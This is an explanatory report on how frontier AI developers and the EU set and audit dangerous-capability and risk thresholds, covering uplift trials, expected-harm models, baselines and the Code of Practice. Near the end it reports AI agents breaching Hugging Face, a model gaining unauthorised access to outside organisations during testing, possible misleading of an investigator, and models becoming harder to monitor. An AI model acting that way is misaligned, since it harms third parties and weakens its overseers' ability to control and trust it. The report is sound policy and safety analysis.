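OpenAI's earlier baseline year can make its threshold easier to cross than Anthropic's. If beginners scored 25% with the resources of 2023 but only 20% with those of 2021, before chatbots were in common use, the 63% from the Opus 4 trial would be an uplift of 2.5 against Anthropic's 2023 baseline and 3.2 against OpenAI's 2021 baseline. If both companies set the limit at 2.8, the model would exceed it under OpenAI's policy but not under Anthropic's.

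Other differences in wording make OpenAI's threshold harder to cross than Anthropic's. OpenAI's requires that the model enable a novice to create the threat. Every participant in Anthropic's trial made critical failures, so an auditor could reasonably conclude that Opus 4 had enabled none of them and was below OpenAI's threshold. But the model had helped the same participants enough that Anthropic couldn't rule out that it had crossed the threshold in Anthropic's own policy.

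Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) defines its threshold more directly in terms of harm. A model reaches the first critical level for these weapons when it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift, in reference scenarios, to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Expected harm depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed, and how much the model helps each of them. A model that more than doubled beginners' scores might add little expected harm and stay below this level if all their plans still failed, while one that gave modest help to many people already close to succeeding could cross it. An auditor applying the test would need estimates of how attackers behave, which planning trials cannot provide.

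OpenAI and Anthropic also have different written rules for unclear evidence. At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff reviews the test results and makes a "holistic judgment". If a model's automated test results stay below preset levels, the group can conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold and recommend no further action. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy instead required Anthropic to show that the model was far enough below the threshold. OpenAI can also reduce its safeguards in some circumstances if a competitor releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards, because the risk added by OpenAI's own model may then be lower.

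OpenAI has also acted when it could not rule out danger. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework, and that it could not rule this out. It tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level, and the company released the model with stronger protections.

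The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The August measures satisfied that rule only if the new controls counted as the missing specification. To decide, an auditor would need to see what OpenAI had specified and when.

### How much flexibility developers should keep

Outside assessors have mostly asked developers for more precise commitments. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have reached only 52%. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would tolerate or specify the capabilities at which they would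 pause development. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies, also called for measurable thresholds in its Summer 2026 edition.

Developers have a serious case for keeping some flexibility. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied more heavily on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced this approach with a requirement to argue from all the evidence, because fixed tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. On the image questions about virology, the experts' average of 22.1% looked like a sensible threshold, but a binding rule based on it would have triggered ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which beat that average but fell well short on other measures.

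The rigid testing schedule also caused problems. Anthropic's first policy required new tests every three months. The company once finished three days late because its staff were still improving their methods for eliciting the model's abilities, and it later extended the interval to six months. It had also promised a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in training compute, but found that it could not predict abilities well enough to tell whether a model was within that margin.

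Anthropic is justified in withholding some thresholds and results because they could show an attacker which stages of a weapons project are hardest. It shares its full assessment with the outside partners who test its models before release, and could also share it with an auditor.

These are good reasons to let developers replace a bad test, but weaker reasons to leave "significantly" undefined or to let the same executives choose the threshold, interpret the result and approve the release. A developer could record the test, the threshold and the rule for unclear results before each trial, and have someone outside the company approve any later change. It could still improve its tests for the next model, but it could not relax the threshold for the current one on its own after seeing the score.

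## Proposals to set thresholds by level of risk

In its analysis, Anthropic treated an uplift of up to 2.8 in a planning trial as acceptable. The public can't tell from that number how many more people might die if a model reached it. Some researchers therefore want to limit the harm itself, and to set capability thresholds low enough to keep harm within that limit.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of such a limit, in which the chance that criminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Many dangerous industries have rules of this kind, but frontier developers mostly don't. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a version of the review of twelve safety frameworks mentioned earlier, scored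 every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

### The case for a limit on harm, and the case for caution

Koessler and colleagues mainly argue that a risk threshold concerns what the public cares about, whereas capability and training compute are only proxies for it. A limit on harm also gives different dangers a common unit. If a company sets its thresholds for hacking and for biological weapons separately, one may allow a hundred times as many expected deaths as the other without anyone noticing. They concede that a company could discover this by estimating the risks, without adopting a limit. But a limit set in advance obliges the company to act on the estimate rather than explain it away. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes several levels of expected harm, with a response to each fixed beforehand. Regulators might like the approach because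 they would not have to prescribe particular safeguards, which may soon be out of date.

The strongest objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and no one has all the relevant knowledge, because companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. A general-purpose model also has too many consequences for its developer to be held responsible for all of them, so someone must decide which ones count toward the threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold might count attacks by malicious users but not harm to workers who lose their jobs.

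Even if a company can't change the risk threshold, it can still bias its risk estimate to stay below it. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate into stages, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and giving each stage to a different assessor, which would make it harder for any one of them to bias the total. They also think regulators may need to make their own estimates. Setting a limit on deaths also requires uncomfortable judgements about the value of a life and how cautious to be. Companies already make these judgements whenever they release a model, though they don't have to write them down.

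Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise, in which a company defines a risk threshold, works out which abilities would push the risk past it, sets capability thresholds accordingly, and relies mainly on those when deciding what to release. The risk estimate would inform the decision but not determine it. For example, an estimate above the risk threshold might oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. They would eventually like regulators to set the risk thresholds, because they think regulators have the most legitimacy to do so.

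This seems the right use of a weak estimate, but the auditor then has to check both whether the model is below the capability threshold and whether the reasoning used to set that threshold was sound.

### From attempts to expected deaths

The basic formula has three terms:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

In an invented example, 20 groups a year attempt a biological attack, 1% of them succeed, and each success kills 1,000 people. A new model then raises the success rate to 1.5%.

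without the model: 20 × 1% × 1,000 = 200 expected deaths a year

with the model: 20 × 1.5% × 1,000 = 300 expected deaths a year

marginal risk: 300 − 200 = 100 expected deaths a year

Koessler and colleagues advise stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks adds far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In this example, the model multiplies the chance of success by 1.5. With only two attempts a year, the same uplift would add 10 expected deaths.

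The formula can also be solved for the chance of success to set a capability threshold. If the government allowed at most 50 extra deaths a year, the total could not exceed 250, and the chance of success could not exceed 250 / (20 × 1,000) = 1.25%. The developer would then have to find the test score that corresponds to a 1.25% chance of success in a real attack. This is the hardest step, because people in a planning trial write plans but don't carry them out.

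A model might also tempt more people to try. If attempts rose from 20 to 30 while the chance of success rose to 1.5%, the expected deaths would be 450. Either change alone would add 100 deaths, but together they would add 250, because the number of attempts is multiplied by the chance of success. A trial that measured only how much the model helped each attacker would leave out 150 of those 250 deaths.

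Safeguards reduce the figure by keeping some attackers from getting help. If they stopped 16 of the original 20 groups from using the model, only four would have the higher chance of success, and the model would add 20 expected deaths instead of 100. The same model could therefore meet a limit of 50 with good safeguards but exceed it if the developer published the weights.

### Why an average is not enough

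An average of 200 deaths a year could come from 20 attacks that each kill 10 people, or from a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills two million. Both risks count equally against a limit on the average, but most governments would not treat them as equal, since a country can recover from the small attacks and prepare for the next one. The rare catastrophe is also much easier to overlook, because it would most likely cause no deaths for decades, and an auditor could learn almost nothing about the risk from their absence.

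Regulators in other industries deal with this by plotting frequency against severity on an F/N diagram. For each number of deaths N, the curve gives the frequency F of events that kill at least that many people. The regulator draws a limit on the same chart, and the curve has to stay below it for every N. The table compares the two risks with an invented limit.

| Deaths in one event | Limit | Frequent small attacks | Rare catastrophe |
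|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once a year | 20 times a year | Once in 10,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in 1,000 years | Never | Once in 10,000 years |
| 1 million or more | Once in 10 million years | Never | Once in 10,000 years |

The small attacks exceed the limit in the first row. The catastrophe is within the limit in the first two rows but exceeds it a thousandfold in the third. An auditor with only the average could not tell which problem the developer needed to fix.

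Regulators disagree widely about where to set such a limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the yearly probability that various authorities accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people. A British authority accepted one in a million for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss authority's limit for fixed installations and tunnels was 100,000 times stricter, at one in 100 billion.

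### Safety goals in aviation and nuclear power

In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) restates this as one catastrophe in 114,155 aircraft years, which assumes that the plane flies continuously. For a plane that flies 3,000 hours a year, the equivalent figure would be about 333,000 years.

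To show directly that a plane has no more than one catastrophe per billion flight hours, a manufacturer would have to test it for about three billion hours without a catastrophe, by the rule of thumb for tests with no failures. No manufacturer can test for that long, but engineers can estimate the rate from the failure rates of the plane's parts. Suppose a plane crashes only if three separate hydraulic systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, a rate that is easy to measure. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in a given hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. The main weakness of this estimate is that the failures may not be independent, since one explosion could cut all three hydraulic lines.

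Britain's nuclear regulator uses two limits. A risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Industries that use two limits typically require a company whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics find this rule vague and say that it can stifle innovation. The approach might still suit AI, because an uncertain estimate could fall between the limits and lead to more safety work, whereas a single limit would require a yes-or-no decision.

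American nuclear regulators use their goals mainly to decide what safety measures to require of power plants in general. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI.

A limit also has to specify which accidents it covers. The American space industry used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. It later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the old total of 90 in a million. An AI developer that sets the same limit separately for each of five kinds of misuse could stay within all five and still create almost five times the risk that one limit allows.

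Frontier AI lacks the failure records behind these estimates. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that nuclear engineers often start from past component failure rates, while numerical estimates for AI usually come from experts. It adds that aviation deals mostly with accidents, while frontier AI frameworks deal more with deliberate misuse. This difference undermines the multiplication. Three content filters that each miss one dangerous request in 1,000 will together let through more than one in a billion if an attacker keeps rewording the request until it gets past all of them.

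Data on harm that AI has already caused are also scarce. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks at least puts an upper bound on the risk from biological weapons so far. Nuclear power has the same problem to a lesser degree, since nuclear regulators also ask experts about events too rare to have left a record.

Even with good data, someone has to choose the acceptable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and that many arrived at the same limit, a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for an individual. The maritime industry did more than copy a limit. It took a ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied it to ships. This method would work badly for AI, because a developer's revenue leaves out much of the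 value of a scientific discovery.

### Turning test scores into risk estimates

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to fill the gap by asking experts what a test score implies about real attacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes its first pilot, which used five exercises from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking problems. The easiest of the five exercises had taken the fastest human team seven minutes, and the hardest had taken five and a half hours.

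The experts considered a criminal gang that had already got into a large company's systems and now had to create and deploy malware. The experts were told to assume that the gang had a 25% chance of success without a language model. For each exercise, they estimated its chance with a model that could solve that exercise but nothing harder. They then discussed their estimates in one of two groups and revised them. On average, they thought that the models of the time raised the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to 40–65%.

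Those ranges don't show how sharply the experts disagreed. Five experts remained after exclusions for misreading the question. For the hardest exercise, the three in one group gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in the other group both gave 38%. The average, 58%, falls between the two groups' estimates and matches none of them.

The groups interpreted the exercises differently. The more worried group thought that many gangs lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such problems would help them a great deal. The other group thought that real malware development is messier than a self-contained puzzle and that few criminals know how to use a model effectively. If nothing else in the formula changed, expected harm would nearly triple on the first view and rise by about half on the second. The two groups would therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same score under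 a rule that forbade doubling the risk. Murray and colleagues recognise that more hacking exercises would not settle this, and they recommend more direct evidence, such as trials that compare how people do with and without a model.

SaferAI and a larger group of co-authors then modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They divided each one into the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimated these for a world where AI gives attackers no real help, using past incidents and reports from security companies, and had an expert review each model. To check this process, SaferAI changed three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer.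 The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the check covered only that reviewer.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would change the figures. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then met to discuss their answers and estimated again. The team combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's range, and multiplied the values to get a year's damage. This produces a spread of possible damages instead of a single figure.

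Each type of attack required around 50 estimates per expert, which was so much work that the human experts covered only ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight types, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts.

In seven of the nine cases, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve all the test problems. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The team attributes this partly to the language model, which predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers and often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline. So at least part of the apparent reduction probably comes from the method.

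The team had answers from both human experts and the language model only for ransomware against smaller firms. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together widened these gaps, and the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's. The other eight results depend entirely on the language model, so they may well be too low.

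The human experts also disagreed with one another, especially about quantities, and they disagreed more as the test problems got harder. Their estimates of total damage were so skewed that the average was higher than at least three quarters of the results. A few very bad outcomes accounted for much of the expected harm, and people are poor at estimating how likely such outcomes are. The team suggests modelling these outcomes separately and notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that damage exceeds a given amount.

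Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but they think publishing them is useful because it lets experts find exactly where they disagree. The pilot supports this view. It turned an argument about whether a model is "dangerous" into one about whether puzzles resemble real malware, which researchers can investigate.

The tests also go out of date. The team's estimates for late 2025 assumed a model that could solve 55% of Cybench. By July 2026 the best models solved about 93%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which rejects Cybench for that reason.

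Anterola and colleagues used the same kind of formula to compare the thresholds of different companies. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose most of the other inputs themselves, as illustrations. On their central assumptions, a developer with a very capable model would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release allows to keep the added damage below $1 billion. That amount is one of the figures that American state laws use to define a catastrophic risk. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any number.

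The threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose for hacking is a test of ability that does not depend on their dollar estimates of harm, although they set out to base thresholds on harm. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network within a fixed budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six.

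Their rule also has a statistical flaw, because one lucky run can still decide the verdict. They try to prevent this by requiring the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, but a single success in ten attempts already puts the lower end at about 0.25%.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Marginal risk depends on what the developer compares its model with. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the world at some earlier date and the developer's previous model. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts two broad approaches. A developer can use a fixed historical baseline and measure every model against the same year, as Anthropic did with 2023. Or it can use what the Forum calls marginal risk assessment and measure what the model adds to whatever is available now, including other companies' models.

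A fixed baseline is clear and consistent. But the Forum argues that it could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. A moving baseline accounts for these changes but lets small increases in risk accumulate, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

Suppose that expected deaths start at 200 a year and that each release may carry 10% more risk than the last.

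| Release | Expected deaths a year | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 242 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 266 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 293 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 322 | 10% | 61% |
| 6 | 354 | 10% | 77% |
| 7 | 390 | 10% | 95% |

If each release raises the risk by the permitted 10% over the previous level, the risk nearly doubles after seven releases (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), although every developer has followed the rule. Seven competitors with one release each could produce this result in a few months. If the 10% were measured from a fixed baseline, the second release would already have failed.

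*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that risk can build up gradually if each new system is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last. It also describes a principle that prevents this, which European transport regulators use and which is known by its French initials, GAMAB. Under GAMAB, a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so the baseline can move but the risk cannot rise. The principle suits trains better than AI models, because a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas attackers can often keep using an old model alongside the new one, especially if the old model's weights are public. Two models that are equally risky on their own may therefore be riskier together.

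In mid-2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft compared its models with the tools available at the time, including models with public weights. Meta asked whether a model enabled something that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not. If a rival had already released an equally capable model, a new model could add 100 expected deaths under Anthropic's approach and none under Meta's. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers did not consistently specify which kind of baseline they used. An auditor needs to know this to interpret the result.

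### When an equally capable model is already available

Developers have a serious argument for comparing their models with competitors' models. Suppose a rival has released a model that anyone can download, and it raises the attackers' chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. A second company with an equally capable model can't prevent the 100 extra deaths by withholding it, because attackers can already use the rival's. Withholding the second model, or adding strict filters to it, would mainly inconvenience legitimate users. Some companies' policies therefore let them weaken their safeguards in this situation, as GovAI describes.

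The argument holds only if the rival's model is just as useful to attackers and stays available. A company can withdraw or repair a model that runs on its own servers, but can't recall one that people have downloaded. If the rival later fixed its filters, the second company's model would become the easier one to misuse. An auditor would also need to know how well the rival's safeguards work, and the rival has little reason to help. According to the Forum, OpenAI's policy allows such a change only if the company confirms that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges it publicly, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

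The argument is weaker when nobody has released such a model yet and each developer only expects the others to. Koessler and colleagues worry that every company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. In *marginal risk is bs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that with only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another disagreed and began an example with three developers and an independent 80% probability for each. If that is the probability of releasing a model that leads to a disaster, the chance that at least one developer does so is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. If one developer drops out, the chance is still 1 − 0.2² = 96%. Each developer could therefore truthfully say that stopping alone would reduce the risk by only about three percentage points, even though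 the risk would disappear if all three stopped.

An auditor could ask for both comparisons. In the downloadable-model example, the second company would report that its release adds almost nothing to the present risk, and that AI has added 100 expected deaths a year since the fixed baseline. The smaller figure is relevant to whether this company should hold back its model, and the larger one to whether the industry has exceeded what the public would accept. But an auditor can't hold any single developer to the larger figure. A regulator would have to set the overall limit and divide it among the companies. The "risk budget" in *CENTRY* (2026), a recent proposal for regulating AI by expected harm, divides the allowance among the components of one AI system, which is easier than dividing it among competitors.

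## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union has begun to regulate frontier AI without setting an overall limit on harm. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The details are in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter agrees to set its own thresholds, justify them to a regulator, and release a model only if the risk is acceptable by those thresholds.

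### Which models it covers and what signing means

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. A systemic risk is one that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Training compute is only a proxy for this risk, so a developer can contest the presumption. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

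The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5–15 companies would have to meet these obligations. But in a statement accompanying the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They urged the Commission to update this threshold, consider thresholds based on capability, and give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. Otherwise, companies with fairly ordinary models would have to follow procedures written for frontier models.

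Signing is voluntary. The European Commission describes the Code as a tool that helps developers demonstrate compliance with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's obligations and demonstrate compliance another way. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, could in principle find that a company had followed the Code and still broken the law.

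### Taking one risk through the chapter

Suppose a developer is preparing to release a model that is good at hacking. The scores and limits in this example are invented, but the steps come from the chapter.

Every signatory must examine four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to elections or public mental health. The developer writes scenarios for each risk. In one cyber offence scenario, a criminal gang with no skilled hackers uses the model to break into hospital networks and demand ransoms.

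The developer then defines risk tiers, which are a form of capability threshold. For the four listed risks, the tiers must be measurable, describe what the model can do, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. This developer bases its tiers on a test with 100 simulated attacks.

| Tier | Attacks the model completes | What would make the risk acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–59 | Training the model to refuse harmful requests |
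| 2 | 60–89 | Filters that also stop at least 95% of a red team's harmful requests |
| 3 | 90 or more | Nothing the developer has yet, so it can't release the model |

The right-hand column contains the acceptance criteria. The developer must explain why meeting them would keep the risk acceptable. It must also estimate when it will have a model in a higher tier than any of its existing ones.

Next, the developer tests the model using methods that are at least state of the art. It must elicit the model's capabilities as well as the gang is likely to. It must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but it can use a label such as "moderate" instead of calculating expected deaths or damage. The model completes 48 of the 100 attacks, which puts it in tier 1.

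The developer can't rely on that score alone and has to add a safety margin, because the model may improve after the assessment, the tests may have understated its ability, and the safeguards may fail. The developer adds six points for planned updates and eight for attackers who might get more out of the model than the developer's testers did. This raises the score to 62, so the developer treats the model as tier 2. The developer's filters stopped 97% of the red team's harmful requests, but it subtracts four percentage points for undiscovered attack methods. That leaves 93%, below the required 95%, so the risk is not acceptable.

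Signatories must make the margin "appropriate", but the chapter gives no figure. If this developer had added 10 points to the score instead of 14, the result would have been 58, and the developer could have released the model with refusal training alone.

A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must hold back or restrict the model, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. If the model is already on the market, the signatory may have to withdraw or recall it. In the example, the developer builds better filters that stop 99.5% of the requests. After the four-point deduction, the figure is 95.5%, so the release can go ahead.

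The developer explains this decision in a Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives by the day of release. The report includes the test results, the safety margin, the reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the Office can ask for more. Five samples can easily miss grading errors. If the developer had graded 10 of the 100 attacks wrongly, five random samples would include at least one of those errors only about 42% of the time.

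The developer must update the report if something undermines the report's reasoning and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

### What the AI Office can contest

The signatory chooses the tiers, the tests, the acceptance criteria and the size of the margin. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories must define the criteria in advance, which stops them from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. This constraint is useful but loose, because signatories can revise their frameworks. If the developer in the example moved the start of tier 2 from 60 attacks to 65, the model's adjusted score of 62 would put it back in tier 1.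 The developer would have to record how and why it had changed the tier and give the Office the revised framework within five business days, but no rule in the chapter specifically forbids the change.

The Office could object that a tier isn't measurable, that the tests fall short of the state of the art, or that the margin ignores weak elicitation. It would have more trouble arguing that tier 2 should start at 50, because the chapter contains no number to compare it with. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of these models accept as best, so the industry partly determines the standard that applies to it.

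The Code is more precise about security and incident reporting. A signatory's security must protect against attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a death within ten days. An auditor can check the dates on these reports without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

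However, the chapter doesn't require an outside audit of the whole company. Each signatory reviews its own framework at least once a year, checking whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. Signatories obtain external assurance "as appropriate". The rules on outside testing of models are stricter.

### External evaluators and their access

Independent external evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, must test a model as part of the full risk assessment before release. One of the two exceptions is for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier reference model. The new model's benchmark scores can't be higher, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must see no other reason to expect more risk. A model released before the Code was final can serve as the reference even if it never went through the full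 process. This exception should rarely apply to a new frontier model, which will normally outscore its predecessors.

The other exception applies when a developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as a source of extra uncertainty, but the chapter doesn't specify how much uncertainty to add.

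An independent evaluator can't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. This may be hard when testing is expensive. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR investigated using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used an OpenAI model to read more than 70,000 messages between agents, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. This was an incident inquiry, not an evaluation under the Code, but evaluators who test large groups of agents are likely to face similar costs.

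Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. The chapter says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, but it is much less clear about access. Evaluators should be able to see the model's internal calculations "as appropriate", and a cautious company could interpret this as allowing it to always refuse.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to make the term more concrete. It matches each level to one of the standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate".

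| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What else they learn | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts, read the answers and reasoning, switch off filters, and use a version without safety training | The model's standing instructions, topics in the training data, and how the safeguards work | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also train the model further on their own data and see how probable it considers each token | Detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests | State of the art |
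| AL3 | Also view and change the model's internal calculations | A breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More innovative |

They suggest AL1 could suit a minor update, AL2 a significant jump in capability, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the test results. They read the Code as requiring at least AL1.

Deeper access makes tests more rigorous. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator at AL1 would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the probability of every token can calculate the probability of that exact answer directly. Further training can also bring out abilities that the model's refusals conceal.

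The same access creates security risks. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and a leaked record of how evaluators got past the safeguards would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and requiring confidentiality agreements. They conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach". That seems right for most of its elements, since companies have already provided them to some evaluators, though not necessarily all together. But Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public information about current access and that others may interpret the Code differently.

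Time is a simpler problem. External evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, but even AL1 includes at least 20 business days. A longer evaluation could delay the release, and the developer might change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply.

After release, signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is at least as safe as a reference model. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

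### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesperson said in September that it could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

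A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, set up on June 1, gives the Commission a source of technical warnings that doesn't depend on the companies. If the panel concludes that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can issue a "qualified alert", which activates the Commission's investigative powers. A third of the members, or 20 people, can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. At least 80% of the members must come from the EU or closely associated European countries, with no more than three from any one country.

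The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how developers protected their models from theft, what access they gave external evaluators and how they monitored use after release. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it.

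By October, the Office had also asked OpenAI about agents that had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November, the Commission asked for more detail about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

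On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

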